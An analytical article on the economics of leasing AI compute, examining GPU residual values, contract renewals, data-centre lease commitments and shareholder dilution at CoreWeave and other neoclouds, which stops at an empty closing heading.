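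Most financial models assume either that the chips are worthless after five years or that the rent stays the same, according to *The Hidden Second Half of AI Compute Leasing*, a gu-log blog post about SemiAnalysis' work. In the post's example, the first assumption gives a return of 3.5% and the second gives 12.4%. SemiAnalysis expects owners to keep renting out clusters after a five-year lease, but at much lower hourly rates.

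CoreWeave's lenders value GPUs cautiously. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that they write GPUs down evenly over six years and assume no resale value. On that schedule, the equipment in the example is worth $10,000 after five years, and an owner who got that much for it would earn about 8%.

### Renewing with the same customer

Renewal is the cheapest outcome for both sides. The cluster already suits the customer's work, the customer doesn't have to copy its data to a new site, and the chips don't sit idle between contracts if the two companies agree early enough.

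Cape Fear Advisors describes the price range in which the neocloud and its customer bargain. The bottom is the price below which the neocloud would rather leave the rack switched off. In the example, that is 72 cents an hour, or $1.20 if the neocloud could also give up the data-centre space. The top is what it would cost the customer to produce the same computing itself.

A hyperscaler that needed a 5% return could run the example cluster for $2.87 an hour. If a new chip five years later cost the same and did twice the work, the hyperscaler would pay about $1.44 for the work an old chip does in an hour. It would pay 96 cents if the new chip did three times the work, and 72 cents if it did four times, which would leave no room to negotiate. The owner can get $2.27 from such a customer only if new chips do less than 1.3 times as much work per dollar as the old ones.

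That limit applies only if the customer can get new chips and somewhere to put them. Many couldn't in 2026, so they kept their H100s. A customer that stays also avoids about a month of setup, worth around 4% of the bill for a two-year renewal.

A large customer with its own data centres can bargain harder than a start-up without any. CoreWeave has become a little less exposed to such a customer, because its largest customer supplied 40% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 67% in 2025.

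### Renting to smaller customers

If the first customer leaves, the neocloud can divide the cluster among many smaller customers. In August 2026 CoreWeave's list price for an H100 on demand was $6.16 an hour, according to Spheron (2026), a rival GPU rental company. At that price a chip would need customers for only 35% of the year to earn as much as it would at $2.27 an hour for 95% of the year.

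Few customers with bargaining power pay the list price. Spheron calculates that CoreWeave's largest discount for reserving capacity, 60%, would cut the H100's price to about $2.46 an hour. CoreWeave charges roughly the same for spot capacity, which requires no commitment. Other clouds charge much less. The median on-demand price for chips released between 2020 and 2023 was $1.60 an hour in November. At that price and 95% occupancy, the example chip would earn $3,300 a year after running costs, and two such years would give it a residual value of only $5,750.

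Smaller customers also cost more to serve. If the example's $1,800 a year for staff and support doubled, the owner would need another 22 cents an hour. Wiping the machines, dividing up the cluster and signing the new customers might take one to three months, and each empty month adds roughly 10 cents to the hourly rent needed over two years.

Many of these customers would use old chips for inference on single servers, which doesn't need a very fast network between racks. The owner would then earn little further return on the $6,000 per chip it spent on that network.

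### Selling tokens instead of hours

A neocloud can also use the chips in its own inference service, which charges customers for the tokens a model produces. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Michael Intrator described the company's service as a way to get the most out of GPUs coming off contract. Annualized bookings for the service had grown from $1 million to more than $100 million within a few months, and management expected at least $250 million by year-end.

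A chip has to bring in about $18,900 a year to match what it would earn at $2.27 an hour. At that rate, $250 million of sales would use around 13,000 chips.

A neocloud can use its chips in its inference business for a few weeks between two contracts, so it loses less income while it looks for a tenant. But it has to pay for the software and bears the risk that users don't come.

Selling inference does not protect old chips from competition with new ones. Token buyers usually don't know or care which chip produced the answer. If rivals with newer chips can produce the same tokens at a fraction of the cost, they set the price, and the old chip earns only what that price leaves after its running costs. The most promising work for old chips is running smaller models, which don't need the newest racks.

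### Selling or replacing the chips

Second-hand prices suggest that a sale would usually bring in too little. The A100 lost about 27% of its value a year on eBay. If the example's $48,000 of chips and servers lost value at the same rate, they would sell for about $10,000 after five years, and the cluster's return would be about 8%. At the older V100's rate of 48% a year, they would sell for about $1,800 and the return would be 4.4%. The owner would also have to pay for removal, data wiping and transport.

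Those prices come from sales of individual cards. The newest Nvidia systems come as whole racks, which only a buyer with a suitable building could use. Cape Fear Advisors notes that owners rarely dismantle or move a rack once it is running. A neocloud that tried to sell 50,000 chips at once would also probably have to accept much less per chip than the price of a single card.

Credit agreements at CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale also restrict sales of GPU servers. They exclude the servers from the usual permission to sell assets in the ordinary course of business, so the companies would generally have to get their lenders' consent or repay the loan before selling them.

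Replacement makes sense when the site's power is worth more than the old chips. The owner removes them, spends another $60,000 per chip and goes through the start-up period again, which cost $3,250 per chip in the example when it took three months. Ordering the new servers well before the old contract expires can keep the 8 to 16 weeks of delivery time from lengthening the gap in revenue. The old chips bring in only their second-hand price. The owner keeps the value of a working power connection, though an owner that leases the site may have to share that value with the landlord.

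### Pricing in value that nobody has earned

Neoclouds have to estimate residual value before bidding for a contract. Suppose three of them have the same costs as the example cluster, want a 10% return and compete for the same five-year contract.

| Expected value of the equipment after five years | Lowest acceptable price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.10 |
| $12,000 | $2.87 |
| $24,000 | $2.63 |

The customer will probably choose the neocloud that offers $2.63. If the equipment turns out to be worthless, that neocloud will have collected $59,400 per chip after running costs, slightly less than it spent. The winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the most, which economists call the winner's curse.

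Each $10,000 of expected residual value lets a neocloud cut its price by about 20 cents an hour. The customer gets that discount from the first month, but the neocloud has to wait five years to learn whether the value exists. Until then, a neocloud that assumes a high residual value signs more contracts and reports a larger backlog than its more careful rivals. The pressure to bid this way is strongest when capacity is easy to find, because in a shortage customers compete for chips and sellers can refuse such low prices.

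IREN's contract with Microsoft seems to rely on income earned after it ends. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that a builder needs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year per megawatt to recover its construction and equipment costs within five years. Microsoft pays about $9.7 million, and IREN also has to cover its running costs from that. Some reliance on later income is normal, because IREN owns the site and a building should last much longer than five years. IREN's contract with Nvidia, at more than $18 million, relies far less on later income.

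CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts in August that the company's business does not rely on a second contract. He said the first contract repays the loan on the cluster and earns an attractive return, so any later income is extra. If he is right, CoreWeave's contracts are more like the example at $3.10 or above than at $2.80.

An owner can end up with a debt-free cluster and still earn a poor return, though. At $2.80 an hour, the contract in the example also repays the lender in full, but the owner loses about 3% a year on its own money. CoreWeave pays for part of each cluster with parent-level debt, which remains after the contract-backed loan is repaid. On the same call, Agrawal welcomed the August loan, which runs for about five years against contracts averaging about three, so the clusters behind it may still carry debt when their first customers leave.

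### The renewals so far

The most useful renewal figure dates from November 2025, when Intrator reported that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s two quarters early, at a price within 5% of the original. It was the company's first contract of that size to near expiry.

That is a surprisingly good price, given that the midpoint of one-year H100 rents in SemiAnalysis' survey fell by about 43% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. If the original contract dated from 2023, either its price was already low because the contract was long, or the customer paid well above the market to stay. The renewal might also include extra services or be part of a larger deal. Cape Fear Advisors recommends checking how much the two parties depend on each other before treating any renewal price as a market price, which is good advice here because CoreWeave hasn't published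 the terms.

Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025* (2026) reports a second figure from CoreWeave, that average H100 prices in the fourth quarter of 2025 were within 10% of their level at the start of that year. It also reports that A100 prices had risen. The 10% figure compares two averages less than a year apart, though some summaries present it as a comparison between renewed contracts and their first price. If the average covers all the H100s CoreWeave rents out, it would have changed little whatever the market did, because most customers were still paying prices fixed earlier.

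In August 2026 CoreWeave announced an A100 contract that extends into 2029, nine years after Nvidia introduced the chip. The contract is strong evidence that someone still finds the A100 useful, but weaker evidence about returns, because management called the price "attractive" without giving a figure or the number of chips. Two managers also compared current prices with different periods. Intrator said older chips were renting at or above their price of "years ago", while Agrawal compared them with "about a year ago", when H100 rents were already low.

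Intrator said on CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that nine of the company's ten largest customers had signed more than one agreement, and that one hyperscaler had signed six. Most of the repeat agreements were presumably for additional chips, so they show that customers like the service, but they don't show what customers would pay for the same chips five years later.

AI laboratories also renewed H100 and H200 contracts with providers other than CoreWeave in early 2026. But Anthropic is giving up about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is offering at 23% below the market price. If owners of large clusters generally have to accept such a discount, the owner in the example would need a market rent of about $2.95 to collect $2.27.

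### When the large contracts end

So far few chips have reached the end of a contract, and Agrawal said in August that capacity up for renewal was "a very limited part of our fleet". But Intrator told investors in November that more than 130,000 of CoreWeave's GPUs would come off contract in 2027 and about 170,000 in 2028. The title of 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026) overstates what Intrator said, which was only that customers were competing for the capacity.

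Raising the hourly rent of 130,000 chips by $1 adds about $1.1 billion to annual revenue. In November CoreWeave raised its forecast of 2026 adjusted operating income to between $1.275 billion and $1.375 billion, so the prices it gets in 2027 will greatly affect its profits.

The table adds the large published contracts. Where a company has given only a contract's length, the end date is the earliest possible, counted from the signing.

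| End date | Contract | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Various CoreWeave customers | over 130,000 chips |
| 2028 | Various CoreWeave customers | about 170,000 chips |
| April 2029 | OpenAI with CoreWeave | up to $4 billion |
| 2030 or later | OpenAI with CoreWeave | up to $11.9 billion |
| Late 2030 or later | Microsoft with IREN | $9.7 billion |
| Late 2030 or later | Meta with Nebius | about $3 billion |
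| 2031 | Microsoft with Nebius | $17.4 billion or more |
| 2031 or later | Meta with Nebius | up to $27 billion |
| May 2031 | OpenAI with CoreWeave | up to $6.5 billion |
| December 2031 | Meta with CoreWeave | up to $14.2 billion |

The seven contracts that end in 2030 or later are worth about $90 billion, or about $18 billion a year over a five-year term. That yearly amount is more than CoreWeave's current annualized revenue. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI will decide whether to renew nearly all of this business within about two years.

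CoreWeave's building programme points to the same period. It expects to add about 1,000 megawatts in 2026, enough for about 500,000 chips at the example's 2 kilowatts each. The chips rented on five-year contracts will need new contracts in 2031. CoreWeave also expects that by the end of 2026 it will have begun delivering on contracts that make up more than two thirds of its June backlog.

The early renewals are a poor guide to that period. They involved far fewer chips, and at the time customers who left would have struggled to find replacement capacity. The customers had also had little time to build their own data centres, whereas the hyperscalers will have had five more years by 2031. Neoclouds competing for the same few customers will also all have chips of about the same age to rent.

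There is also a reasonable case for optimism. JPMorgan expects chip makers to ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027 alone, so CoreWeave's 500,000 would be a small part of a much larger market by 2031. If demand keeps growing that fast, customers may again take any chip already running. But everyone else's chips from 2026, about 16 million of them, will also be five years old in 2031.

CoreWeave has some protection until April 2032 because Nvidia must buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use (Bloomberg, *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion*, 2025). Spread evenly over that period, the $6.3 billion would rent about 48,000 chips at $2.27 an hour, less than a tenth of the number that CoreWeave may have to rent out again in 2031.

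### Insurance and futures

Aircraft and vehicle leasing companies share this risk by buying residual-value insurance, which pays out if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount on an agreed date.

Suppose an insurer guaranteed the example's owner that each chip would be worth at least $10,000 after five years. If the chips had a 30% chance of being worthless and were otherwise worth more than $10,000, the average payout would be $3,000 per chip. That is about $2,350 in today's money at 5% interest, and it would add 7 cents an hour to the break-even price. A lender might also accept the guarantee as security for about $7,500 of extra borrowing.

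An insurer would charge much more than 7 cents, because rents for chips of the same generation fall together. On 100,000 chips it could owe $1 billion within a few months. It would also have little to base a price on, since Nishball and colleagues found in July 2026 that there was no good reference for the residual value of GPUs. They write that lenders have traditionally wanted some cushion of residual value, among other protections, before financing a project exposed to changing prices.

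Futures would protect a neocloud's rental income, but not the resale value of its chips. A neocloud whose contract ends next year could sell a future on the following year's H100 rent at $2.27 an hour. If a published index then averaged $1.70, the buyer would pay the neocloud the difference of 57 cents an hour, or about $5,000 per chip for the year. If the index averaged $3, the neocloud would pay the buyer 73 cents an hour. Either way, a neocloud renting at the index price would end up with about $2.27. The natural buyers are AI companies that expect to rent chips next year and want protection from higher prices.

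Nishball and colleagues found no active trading in GPU derivatives in July 2026. SemiAnalysis sells a rental index and a model of residual values, so it would gain if this market grew, but its finding is consistent with the wide gap between indices of completed deals and advertised prices. A neocloud that sold futures on one measure and earned rents closer to the other would still be exposed to changes in the gap.

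Futures also require cash early, because exchanges make sellers cover their losses as prices rise, long before the chips earn the higher rent. A neocloud that had sold a year's rent on 130,000 chips would need about $1.1 billion if the price rose by a dollar an hour, and companies with as much debt as CoreWeave might not be able to find it. For now, the practical hedge is to sign the next customer before the current contract ends, as CoreWeave did with its 10,000 H100s.

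## Data-centre leases that outlast the customers

Neoclouds often lease data centres for 10 to 15 years, while their customers sign for about five. When the first customer leaves, the neocloud can still owe its landlord ten years of rent. A neocloud that signs its next customer before then avoids paying for an empty building.

The example cluster's rent is $4,000 a year per chip. Ten more years of rent after the customer leaves comes to $40,000 per chip, two thirds of what the equipment cost. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those payments have a present value of about $24,600 per chip on the day the customer leaves, or $12.3 million per megawatt.

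### CoreWeave's lease commitments

CoreWeave's data-centre leases have initial terms of 5 to 15 years, and some can be extended by up to ten more. At the end of 2025, its current leases had an average of 11 years left, up from nine a year earlier, according to its annual report. Its average customer contract lengthened only from four years to five. The table adds figures from the company's filing for the March quarter (CoreWeave, 2026).

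| CoreWeave's leases | End of 2025 | End of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability on the balance sheet | $8.2 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Total rent still due on those leases | $13.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Rent on signed leases that had not started | $38.5 billion | $40.7 billion |
| Rent on a 16-year lease at one large site, also not started | $13.5–14.4 billion | $18.7–19.6 billion |

CoreWeave's balance sheet includes only leases that have started, at their present value, so most of the rent it has promised appears only in the notes to its accounts. The total was about $66 billion at the end of 2025 and about $77 billion three months later. Both figures exclude some smaller leases, covering 363 megawatts in March, whose rent depends on what the landlord spends on construction.

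At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had a backlog of $66.8 billion in customer commitments and had committed about as much to landlords, but the two sums fall due at different times. The next table uses an assumed 15-year term for the leases in the $38.5 billion group, and an assumed average start date of mid-2027 for those leases and the large site.

| As of the end of 2025 | To the end of 2032 | After 2032 |
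|---|---|---|
| Signed future revenue (remaining performance obligations) | $60.7 billion | none |
| Rent | about $27 billion | about $39 billion |

Nearly three fifths of the rent is due after the last of those customer contracts ends. CoreWeave has since signed many more customers, but their contracts last around five years each and cover only the early part of a 15-year lease.

In the letter to shareholders that opens CoreWeave's annual report, chief executive Michael Intrator writes that the company's instinct is to "never outrun our contracts". That may be true of megawatts, because CoreWeave generally buys equipment only to fill orders, but its data-centre leases last longer than its customer contracts.

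Once all the leases signed by March have started, CoreWeave will owe roughly $5.4 billion a year in rent, on the same assumption about their length. If a tenth of the space stood empty, the rent on it would be about $540 million a year, two fifths of the adjusted operating income the company forecasts for 2026.

So far rent has been manageable. CoreWeave's operating lease cost was $825 million in 2025, or 16% of revenue, close to the example cluster's 17%. Maintenance, security and electricity that landlords bill separately added another $252 million.

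### What an empty hall costs

Few halls are likely to stay empty for ten years, because the neocloud can sublet the space, usually with the landlord's consent, or fill it with new chips. The table shows the lease's cost to the neocloud under different outcomes, as of the day the first customer leaves.

| What happens to the space | Loss per chip | Loss per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| A new tenant pays the same rent at once | none | none |
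| Empty for a year, then the same rent | $3,600 | $1.8 million |
| A new tenant pays 25% less at once | $6,100 | $3.1 million |
| Empty for two years, then 25% less | $11,400 | $5.7 million |
| Empty for all ten years | $24,600 | $12.3 million |

The owner of the example cluster makes only $6,500 per chip over the first contract at $2.80 an hour. The fourth outcome would wipe out that profit, and the last would bring a loss almost four times as large as the profit. To be sure of a 10% return even if the hall stayed empty, the owner would have had to charge about $3.58 an hour from the start instead of $3.10.

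Over a 15-year lease, a neocloud would spend $180,000 per chip place on three sets of equipment at $60,000 each, compared with $60,000 on rent. A neocloud that signs such a lease is counting on raising money for chips twice more. CoreWeave's unsecured notes yielded almost 18% in November 2026, so it can't assume that lenders will provide the money.

A growing company has an easier time because it could put new customers in the vacated halls instead of leasing more buildings. CoreWeave expects to add about 1,000 megawatts in 2026, and the halls that those customers leave around 2031 would hold roughly one year's growth at that pace. But it has already signed leases that start as late as 2029, so it may have committed to the extra space before it knows how much old space customers will vacate.

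### Owners and hyperscalers

IREN owns its sites but faces the same problem. An owner that finances a building at $15 million per megawatt over 15 years makes annual payments about equal to the example cluster's rent, and after five years it still owes about $12 million per megawatt. Unlike a tenant, the owner can sell the site, or keep using it after 15 years without those payments.

Amazon has more ways to use a spare hall, because AWS sells many services besides AI and can install Amazon's own chips. AWS also earned 39.3 cents of operating profit on each dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while CoreWeave lost 1.9 cents before interest, according to *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). AWS could pay the rent on an empty building out of profit, but CoreWeave would have to borrow the money.

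### Which parts of a site lose their value

A data centre contains things that age at very different speeds.

| Part | Who usually pays for it | Main threat to its value |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Neocloud | Better chips |
| Cooling and power equipment in the hall | Largely the neocloud | New racks that need more power or different cooling |
| Shell (the building itself) | Landlord | A poor location or too little backup power for other tenants |
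| Grid connection | Landlord | Weak demand for power at that site |

CoreWeave has spent heavily on cooling and power equipment. Its data-centre equipment and improvements to leased buildings had cost $2.8 billion by the end of 2025, compared with $384 million a year earlier. That is a little over $3 million for each megawatt then in use, although some of the equipment may serve sites that had not yet opened. In March 2026 the company expected to spend another $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion on equipment that its leases require it to install.

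CoreWeave depreciates this equipment over up to 12 years, or over the rest of the lease if that is shorter. A pump or transformer could plausibly last that long, but a working pump would still have to be replaced if the next racks needed a stronger one.

Racks have become much harder to cool. A rack that draws 100 kilowatts gives off the same amount as heat. Fans have to move about 5.5 cubic metres of air every second to remove it if the air warms by 15 degrees Celsius. Water that warms by the same amount can remove the heat at about 1.6 litres a second, so operators pipe liquid directly to the chips, using plumbing that a hall built for fans doesn't have.

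Even a hall built for liquid cooling can be unsuitable for the next generation of GPUs. A hall might have 10 megawatts of power and 100 rack positions, each with pipes and cables for 100 kilowatts. If new racks draw 200 kilowatts, the hall would have enough power for 50 of them, but no position could supply one. The neocloud would have to replace the cables, pipes and cooling units, or fill the hall with older equipment that rents for less.

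Liquid cooling also lacks common standards. Loizeau (2025), of the consulting firm Analysys Mason, warns in *GPUaaS [GPU as a service] revenue will quadruple in the next 5 years* that a departing tenant could leave behind a hall that needs a costly retrofit. Much of the equipment that may need replacing is in the "white space", where the tenant's computers stand, so the tenant often pays most of the cost. Landlords increasingly use modular cooling and power units, which are fairly easy to swap.

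If a retrofit takes six months and costs $3 million per megawatt, about what CoreWeave has spent on fitting out its halls, the neocloud pays $6,000 per chip for the work and $2,000 per chip for rent in the meantime. Recovering this over a new five-year contract at a 10% return adds about 25 cents to the hourly price of each chip. Together, the work and rent cost a third as much as leaving the hall empty for ten years.

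So the need for a retrofit alone should rarely leave a hall empty when someone wants its power. In a weak market, though, the extra 25 cents could lead a customer to choose a newer hall.

CoreWeave has to remove its equipment from some buildings and restore them when the lease ends. The expected cost in its 2025 accounts is $62 million, which is small compared with the rent.

### The landlord's side

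Core Scientific's 12-year agreement with CoreWeave averages $850 million a year. Applied Digital, another data-centre company, has two 15-year leases with CoreWeave worth about $7 billion in total, according to Loizeau, or roughly $470 million a year.

CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific, one of its landlords, so that it would in effect pay part of its rent to itself. The deal fell through in October 2025. The next month, CoreWeave's managers told analysts that Core Scientific's shareholders had wanted too high a price. Those shareholders evidently valued the buildings, or the rents, at more than CoreWeave offered.

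Lenders to a landlord with a single tenant have to judge that tenant's credit. Cape Fear Advisors reports that one landlord building a data centre for CoreWeave borrowed at 9.875%. CoreWeave paid 9.75% on the unsecured notes it sold in April 2026. The similar rates suggest that the landlord's lenders thought the building did little to reduce their risk.

Suppose a landlord spends $15 million per megawatt, borrows 80% of it at 9.875% and repays the loan in equal annual payments over 15 years. It owes its lenders about $1.57 million per megawatt each year. If the annual rent is $2 million per megawatt, a replacement tenant could pay up to about 22% less and still cover the debt payments, ignoring the landlord's own upkeep and taxes.

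Landlords have little security if a tenant stops paying. At the end of March 2026, banks had issued $314 million of letters of credit for CoreWeave, which are promises to pay if CoreWeave doesn't, mostly to back its leases. CoreWeave paid $317 million in cash on its operating leases in the first three months of the year, so the letters covered about one quarter's rent. The leases already running had an average of 11 years left.

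American bankruptcy law limits what a landlord can claim if an insolvent tenant gives up its lease. Apart from unpaid bills, the claim can't exceed the greater of one year's rent or 15% of the rent for the remaining term, and the 15% is capped at three years' rent. With ten years left in the example, the landlord could claim $6,000 of the $40,000 in remaining rent per chip, and it might recover only part of that.

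Some landlords need financing from their tenants before they can build. CoreWeave agreed to lend up to $305 million at 13% to the company building a 78-megawatt data centre for it. The loan is secured on the site's power and cooling equipment.

A guarantee from a stronger company protects the landlord better. By October 2026, Nvidia had promised to cover about $13 billion of payments owed by companies other than OpenAI, largely on neoclouds' leases. If a guarantee let the landlord in the calculation above borrow at 6%, its yearly payments would fall by about $330,000 per megawatt. If the landlord passed on the full saving, the example cluster's costs would fall by 8 cents an hour. If the neocloud failed, the guarantor would have to cover the payments on the empty hall.

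Loizeau advises landlords to sign large tenants for 10 to 15 years, favor those with many customers and, where possible, make sure leases reflect what the neocloud's own customers have promised. If those customers sign for five years, the rent for the remaining five to ten years depends on the neocloud alone.

### Paying more for a shorter lease

A neocloud could avoid the mismatch by leasing for five years, as early neoclouds often did. According to Loizeau, leases of three to five years carried a substantial rent premium, because landlords expected the tenant to leave and feared the cost of refurbishing the hall for the next tenant. The biggest neoclouds now sign longer leases covering more power, partly to get a lower rent.

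At a 10% discount rate, the first five years of rent for the example cluster are worth about $15,200 per chip today, and the following ten years about $15,300. A 20% premium for a five-year lease is therefore worth paying if the chance of having to pay for an empty hall for those ten years is more than about 20%. The premium would add $800 a year per chip, or 10 cents an hour.

A neocloud that is confident of finding new customers should therefore take the long lease and the lower rent. One that depends on a single customer and has poor access to credit should probably pay the premium, but a landlord also has reason to charge that neocloud more.

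A lease with an option to extend is better for the tenant than a short or long fixed lease. With five years fixed and an option on ten more, a neocloud could keep a good site and leave a bad one after five years. But landlords building for a single tenant may find it hard to borrow without the longer commitment.

### Whether scarce power protects the lease

Neoclouds and their landlords can fairly answer most of these worries by pointing out that a site with working power is hard to replace, so somebody will want it whoever the first tenant was. Global Data Center Hub wrote in November 2026 that power was "still the bottleneck" for the industry. According to Bajarin, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had received 137 new requests from large users for a total of about 140,000 megawatts by 2036, more than 80 times what CoreWeave had running in September. Developers file many requests for sites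 they never build, but even a small fraction of this total would add a lot of demand.

Rents also suggest that CoreWeave could sublet its existing halls at a profit. The Energy Mag reports that the company added nearly 500 megawatts between April and June 2026 to reach 1,500, so it had roughly 1,000 in use at the end of March. Its operating lease cost for January to March works out at about $1.7 million a year per megawatt. The large 16-year lease, for 525 megawatts, costs $2.2 million to $2.3 million a year per megawatt. If a new tenant would pay that much for an existing hall, CoreWeave would gain about $600,000 a year per megawatt by subletting it.

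However, that comparison is flattering because the rent on the large site depends on construction costs, up to a limit. Part of the increase may pay for a more expensive building rather than reflect a shortage, and a new tenant might not pay the higher rent for an older hall.

Loizeau reports that landlords are also letting more of their capacity before they finish building it. In September 2025, for example, CoreWeave had committed to $34 billion of rent on leases that had not yet started, according to Fortune, and by the following March the total was about $60 billion. But some of the companies taking this space are neoclouds that rely on a few large customers. If those customers cut back, halls that look fully let could come back onto the market at the same time.

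Cape Fear Advisors describes an Amazon case that shows how long a power shortage can last. In April 2023 AWS asked the utility Entergy Mississippi for power at two sites within about 20 months, but large transformers took up to 48 months. A new state law removed some approval steps and saved about a year, which still left a gap of 16 months.

Amazon's first buildings there began to open in the summer of 2025, a little over two years after the request and only about half a year later than Amazon had wanted. Few companies can get a state to change the law for them, but hyperscalers are the customers that neoclouds most need to keep.

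A hyperscaler that ordered a high-voltage substation at the end of 2026 should have it by the end of 2031, when many customer contracts that began in 2026 will end. Today's shortage is therefore good evidence that a hall that falls empty next year will find a tenant, but much weaker evidence that one that falls empty in 2031 will. A 15-year lease signed in 2026 runs until 2041, about ten years after those contracts end.

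Some sites will also be easier to let than others. Loizeau expects neoclouds to move to cheaper, more remote places and to accept less backup equipment, such as generators, because a training job can tolerate a short interruption. This lowers the rent, but a bank or a general cloud company that needs constant service couldn't use the hall without expensive additions. Unlike a well-connected site near a large city, which has many possible tenants, a remote training site may have only the few companies that train large models.

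If a shortage lasts, the landlord benefits only when the lease ends or its terms let the rent rise. Until then, the neocloud holds the power capacity at the agreed price and keeps any gain from subletting that the lease allows. It also bears the loss if market rents fall.

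## What shareholders own and who bears the losses

When a neocloud's chips earn less than expected, it still owes its landlords, suppliers and lenders the same amounts. Shareholders get whatever remains, so they take the first loss. They also keep any gains, because lenders receive only interest and principal.

### The return on the owner's money

In the example cluster, each chip costs $60,000, of which a loan covers $43,100 and the owner pays $16,900. Over the five years of the loan, the owner receives about $3,070 a year per chip, or $15,350 in total. This is less than the owner invested, so its return depends on what the chips earn afterwards.

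| Rent in years six and seven | Return on the whole $60,000 | Return on the owner's $16,900 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.80 | 12.4% | about 21% |
| $2.27 | 10% | about 16% |
| $1.50 | 5.7% | about 5% |
| None, because the owner scraps the chips | 3.5% | about −3% |

At a rental price of $2.27, the last two years bring in $17,800, more than half of what the owner ever receives. The value of the shares depends at least as much on what old chips will rent for as on the first contract, which investors mostly talk about.

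CoreWeave also borrows part of the owner's share through notes issued by the parent company. Suppose $8,000 of the $16,900 comes from seven-year notes at 9.75%, the rate CoreWeave paid in April 2026, and shareholders supply the other $8,900. At $2.27 an hour, the shareholders' return rises to about 23%. At $1.50, they get back about $6,900 after the company repays the notes, so they lose almost a quarter of their money instead of earning 5%.

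Dina reports that CoreWeave lost $709 million in the third quarter, or $1.27 a share, which implies that it has about 558 million shares. At $47.94, the closing price on December 4, 2026, they were worth $26.8 billion, compared with debt of $46.9 billion. If the combined value of the shares and debt fell by a tenth and the debt kept its full value, the shares would lose more than a quarter of their value.

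### What the usual measures hide

Most investors start from enterprise value, the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash. CoreWeave's enterprise value is about $74 billion before subtracting cash. In the table, its adjusted EBITDA is assumed to still be about 60% of revenue, as it was a year earlier.

| Measure | CoreWeave | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise value divided by yearly EBITDA | about 8 | The cost of replacing chips |
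| Enterprise value per megawatt | $43 million in use, $16 million contracted | Who owns the buildings and how old the chips are |
| Value of the shares per dollar of backlog | 20 cents | Running costs, equipment and debt |
| Free cash flow, January to September 2026 | −$17.9 billion | The difference between growth and upkeep |

The example cluster costs 4.5 times its yearly EBITDA, and even at that price it returns 10% only if the chips rent for $2.27 in years six and seven. CoreWeave's multiple is higher, partly because it has already borrowed for equipment that isn't earning revenue yet. CoreWeave looks more expensive relative to adjusted operating income, which subtracts depreciation. Its enterprise value is about 48 times annualized adjusted operating income for the third quarter, or 23 times the annualized figure management forecasts for the fourth.

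Revenue per megawatt depends on which megawatts the analyst counts. *Neoclouds* (Bajarin, 2026) puts CoreWeave's yearly revenue at $18.5 million per megawatt of active power and $5.3 million per megawatt of contracted power. CoreWeave's revenue was about $9 million per active megawatt in the third quarter, so the higher figure presumably includes revenue from sites that hadn't opened.

In the example at $2.80 an hour, each chip adds $116,500 to the backlog, and the owner collects $15,350 of that, or 13 cents on the dollar. Investors who buy CoreWeave shares at 20 cents per dollar of backlog are therefore counting on better contracts or on income after the contracts end.

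Free cash flow is harder for a company to inflate, but it deducts spending on new sites and spending on replacing old chips alike. A neocloud that stopped buying chips could report excellent free cash flow for a few years while its fleet became obsolete.

Analysts' price targets are also inconclusive. The table uses the average targets in Sirois (2026), *CoreWeave Cratered 40% Year-to-Date*, from November 25.

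| Company | Signed future revenue divided by current yearly revenue | Average target above share price by |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 9 | 170% |
| Nebius | 10 | about 165% |
| IREN | 22 | 307% |

IREN's average analyst price target was $53, which implies a share price of about $13. It also has the most signed revenue relative to what it earns now. Analysts seem to value the capacity IREN has yet to switch on much more highly than investors do. Some targets may also be out of date, since neocloud shares had fallen quickly.

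### New shares and convertible notes

When a company issues new shares, its existing shareholders own a smaller part of it. This makes them worse off if the buyers pay too little for the shares or the company earns too little on the money it raises.

On December 7, CoreWeave announced that the trading firm Jane Street would pay $3 billion for 7 million shares and 43 million pre-funded warrants (Stanciuc, 2026, *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*). The holder of a pre-funded warrant has already paid nearly all of the price and can take the share later. Existing shareholders' combined stake falls to about 92%. Jane Street paid $60 a share, 25% more than the last close, but it also received 50 million ordinary warrants, which let it buy more shares at $95 each until December 2031.

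Those warrants account for most of the apparent premium. *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) values each one at $18 to $32 with a standard option model, which leaves $28 to $42 for the share itself. On those figures, Jane Street paid $0.3 billion to $1 billion less than the shares were worth, and existing shareholders lost 1% to 4% of the value of their holdings.

Borrowing the $3 billion would probably have been worse. At 17.9%, the yield on CoreWeave's notes in late November, interest would have cost $537 million a year. Jane Street also has a reason besides the share price to support CoreWeave, because it signed a $6 billion cloud contract with the company in April. At the time, it paid $109 a share for a $1 billion stake, which has since lost more than half its value on paper.

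CoreWeave has also been selling shares gradually on the open market. When announced in September, the programme could have raised up to $2.92 billion, according to Sunil (2026), in *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave plans $3 billion debt offering amid AI infrastructure boom*. By December 7, it had raised about $650 million.

Convertible notes dilute shareholders only if the share price rises above the conversion price. CoreWeave launched a $3 billion sale of them in September (Hess 2026, *CoreWeave launches US$3 billion bond sale amid growing revenue, debt*) and raised about $4.2 billion from convertibles that quarter. It also paid $566 million for capped calls, options that offset the dilution while the share price is between $97.85 and $199.70. If the lower figure is the conversion price, as it usually is, the notes sold that quarter could become about 43 million shares. The $2.6 billion of notes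 from December 2025, which convert at $107.80, could become another 24 million.

At half those prices, CoreWeave would have to repay the holders $6.8 billion in cash. If the share price recovers instead, Jane Street's warrants will undo some of the protection CoreWeave bought in September, because the warrants start at $95 and have no upper limit.

### The case for the shares

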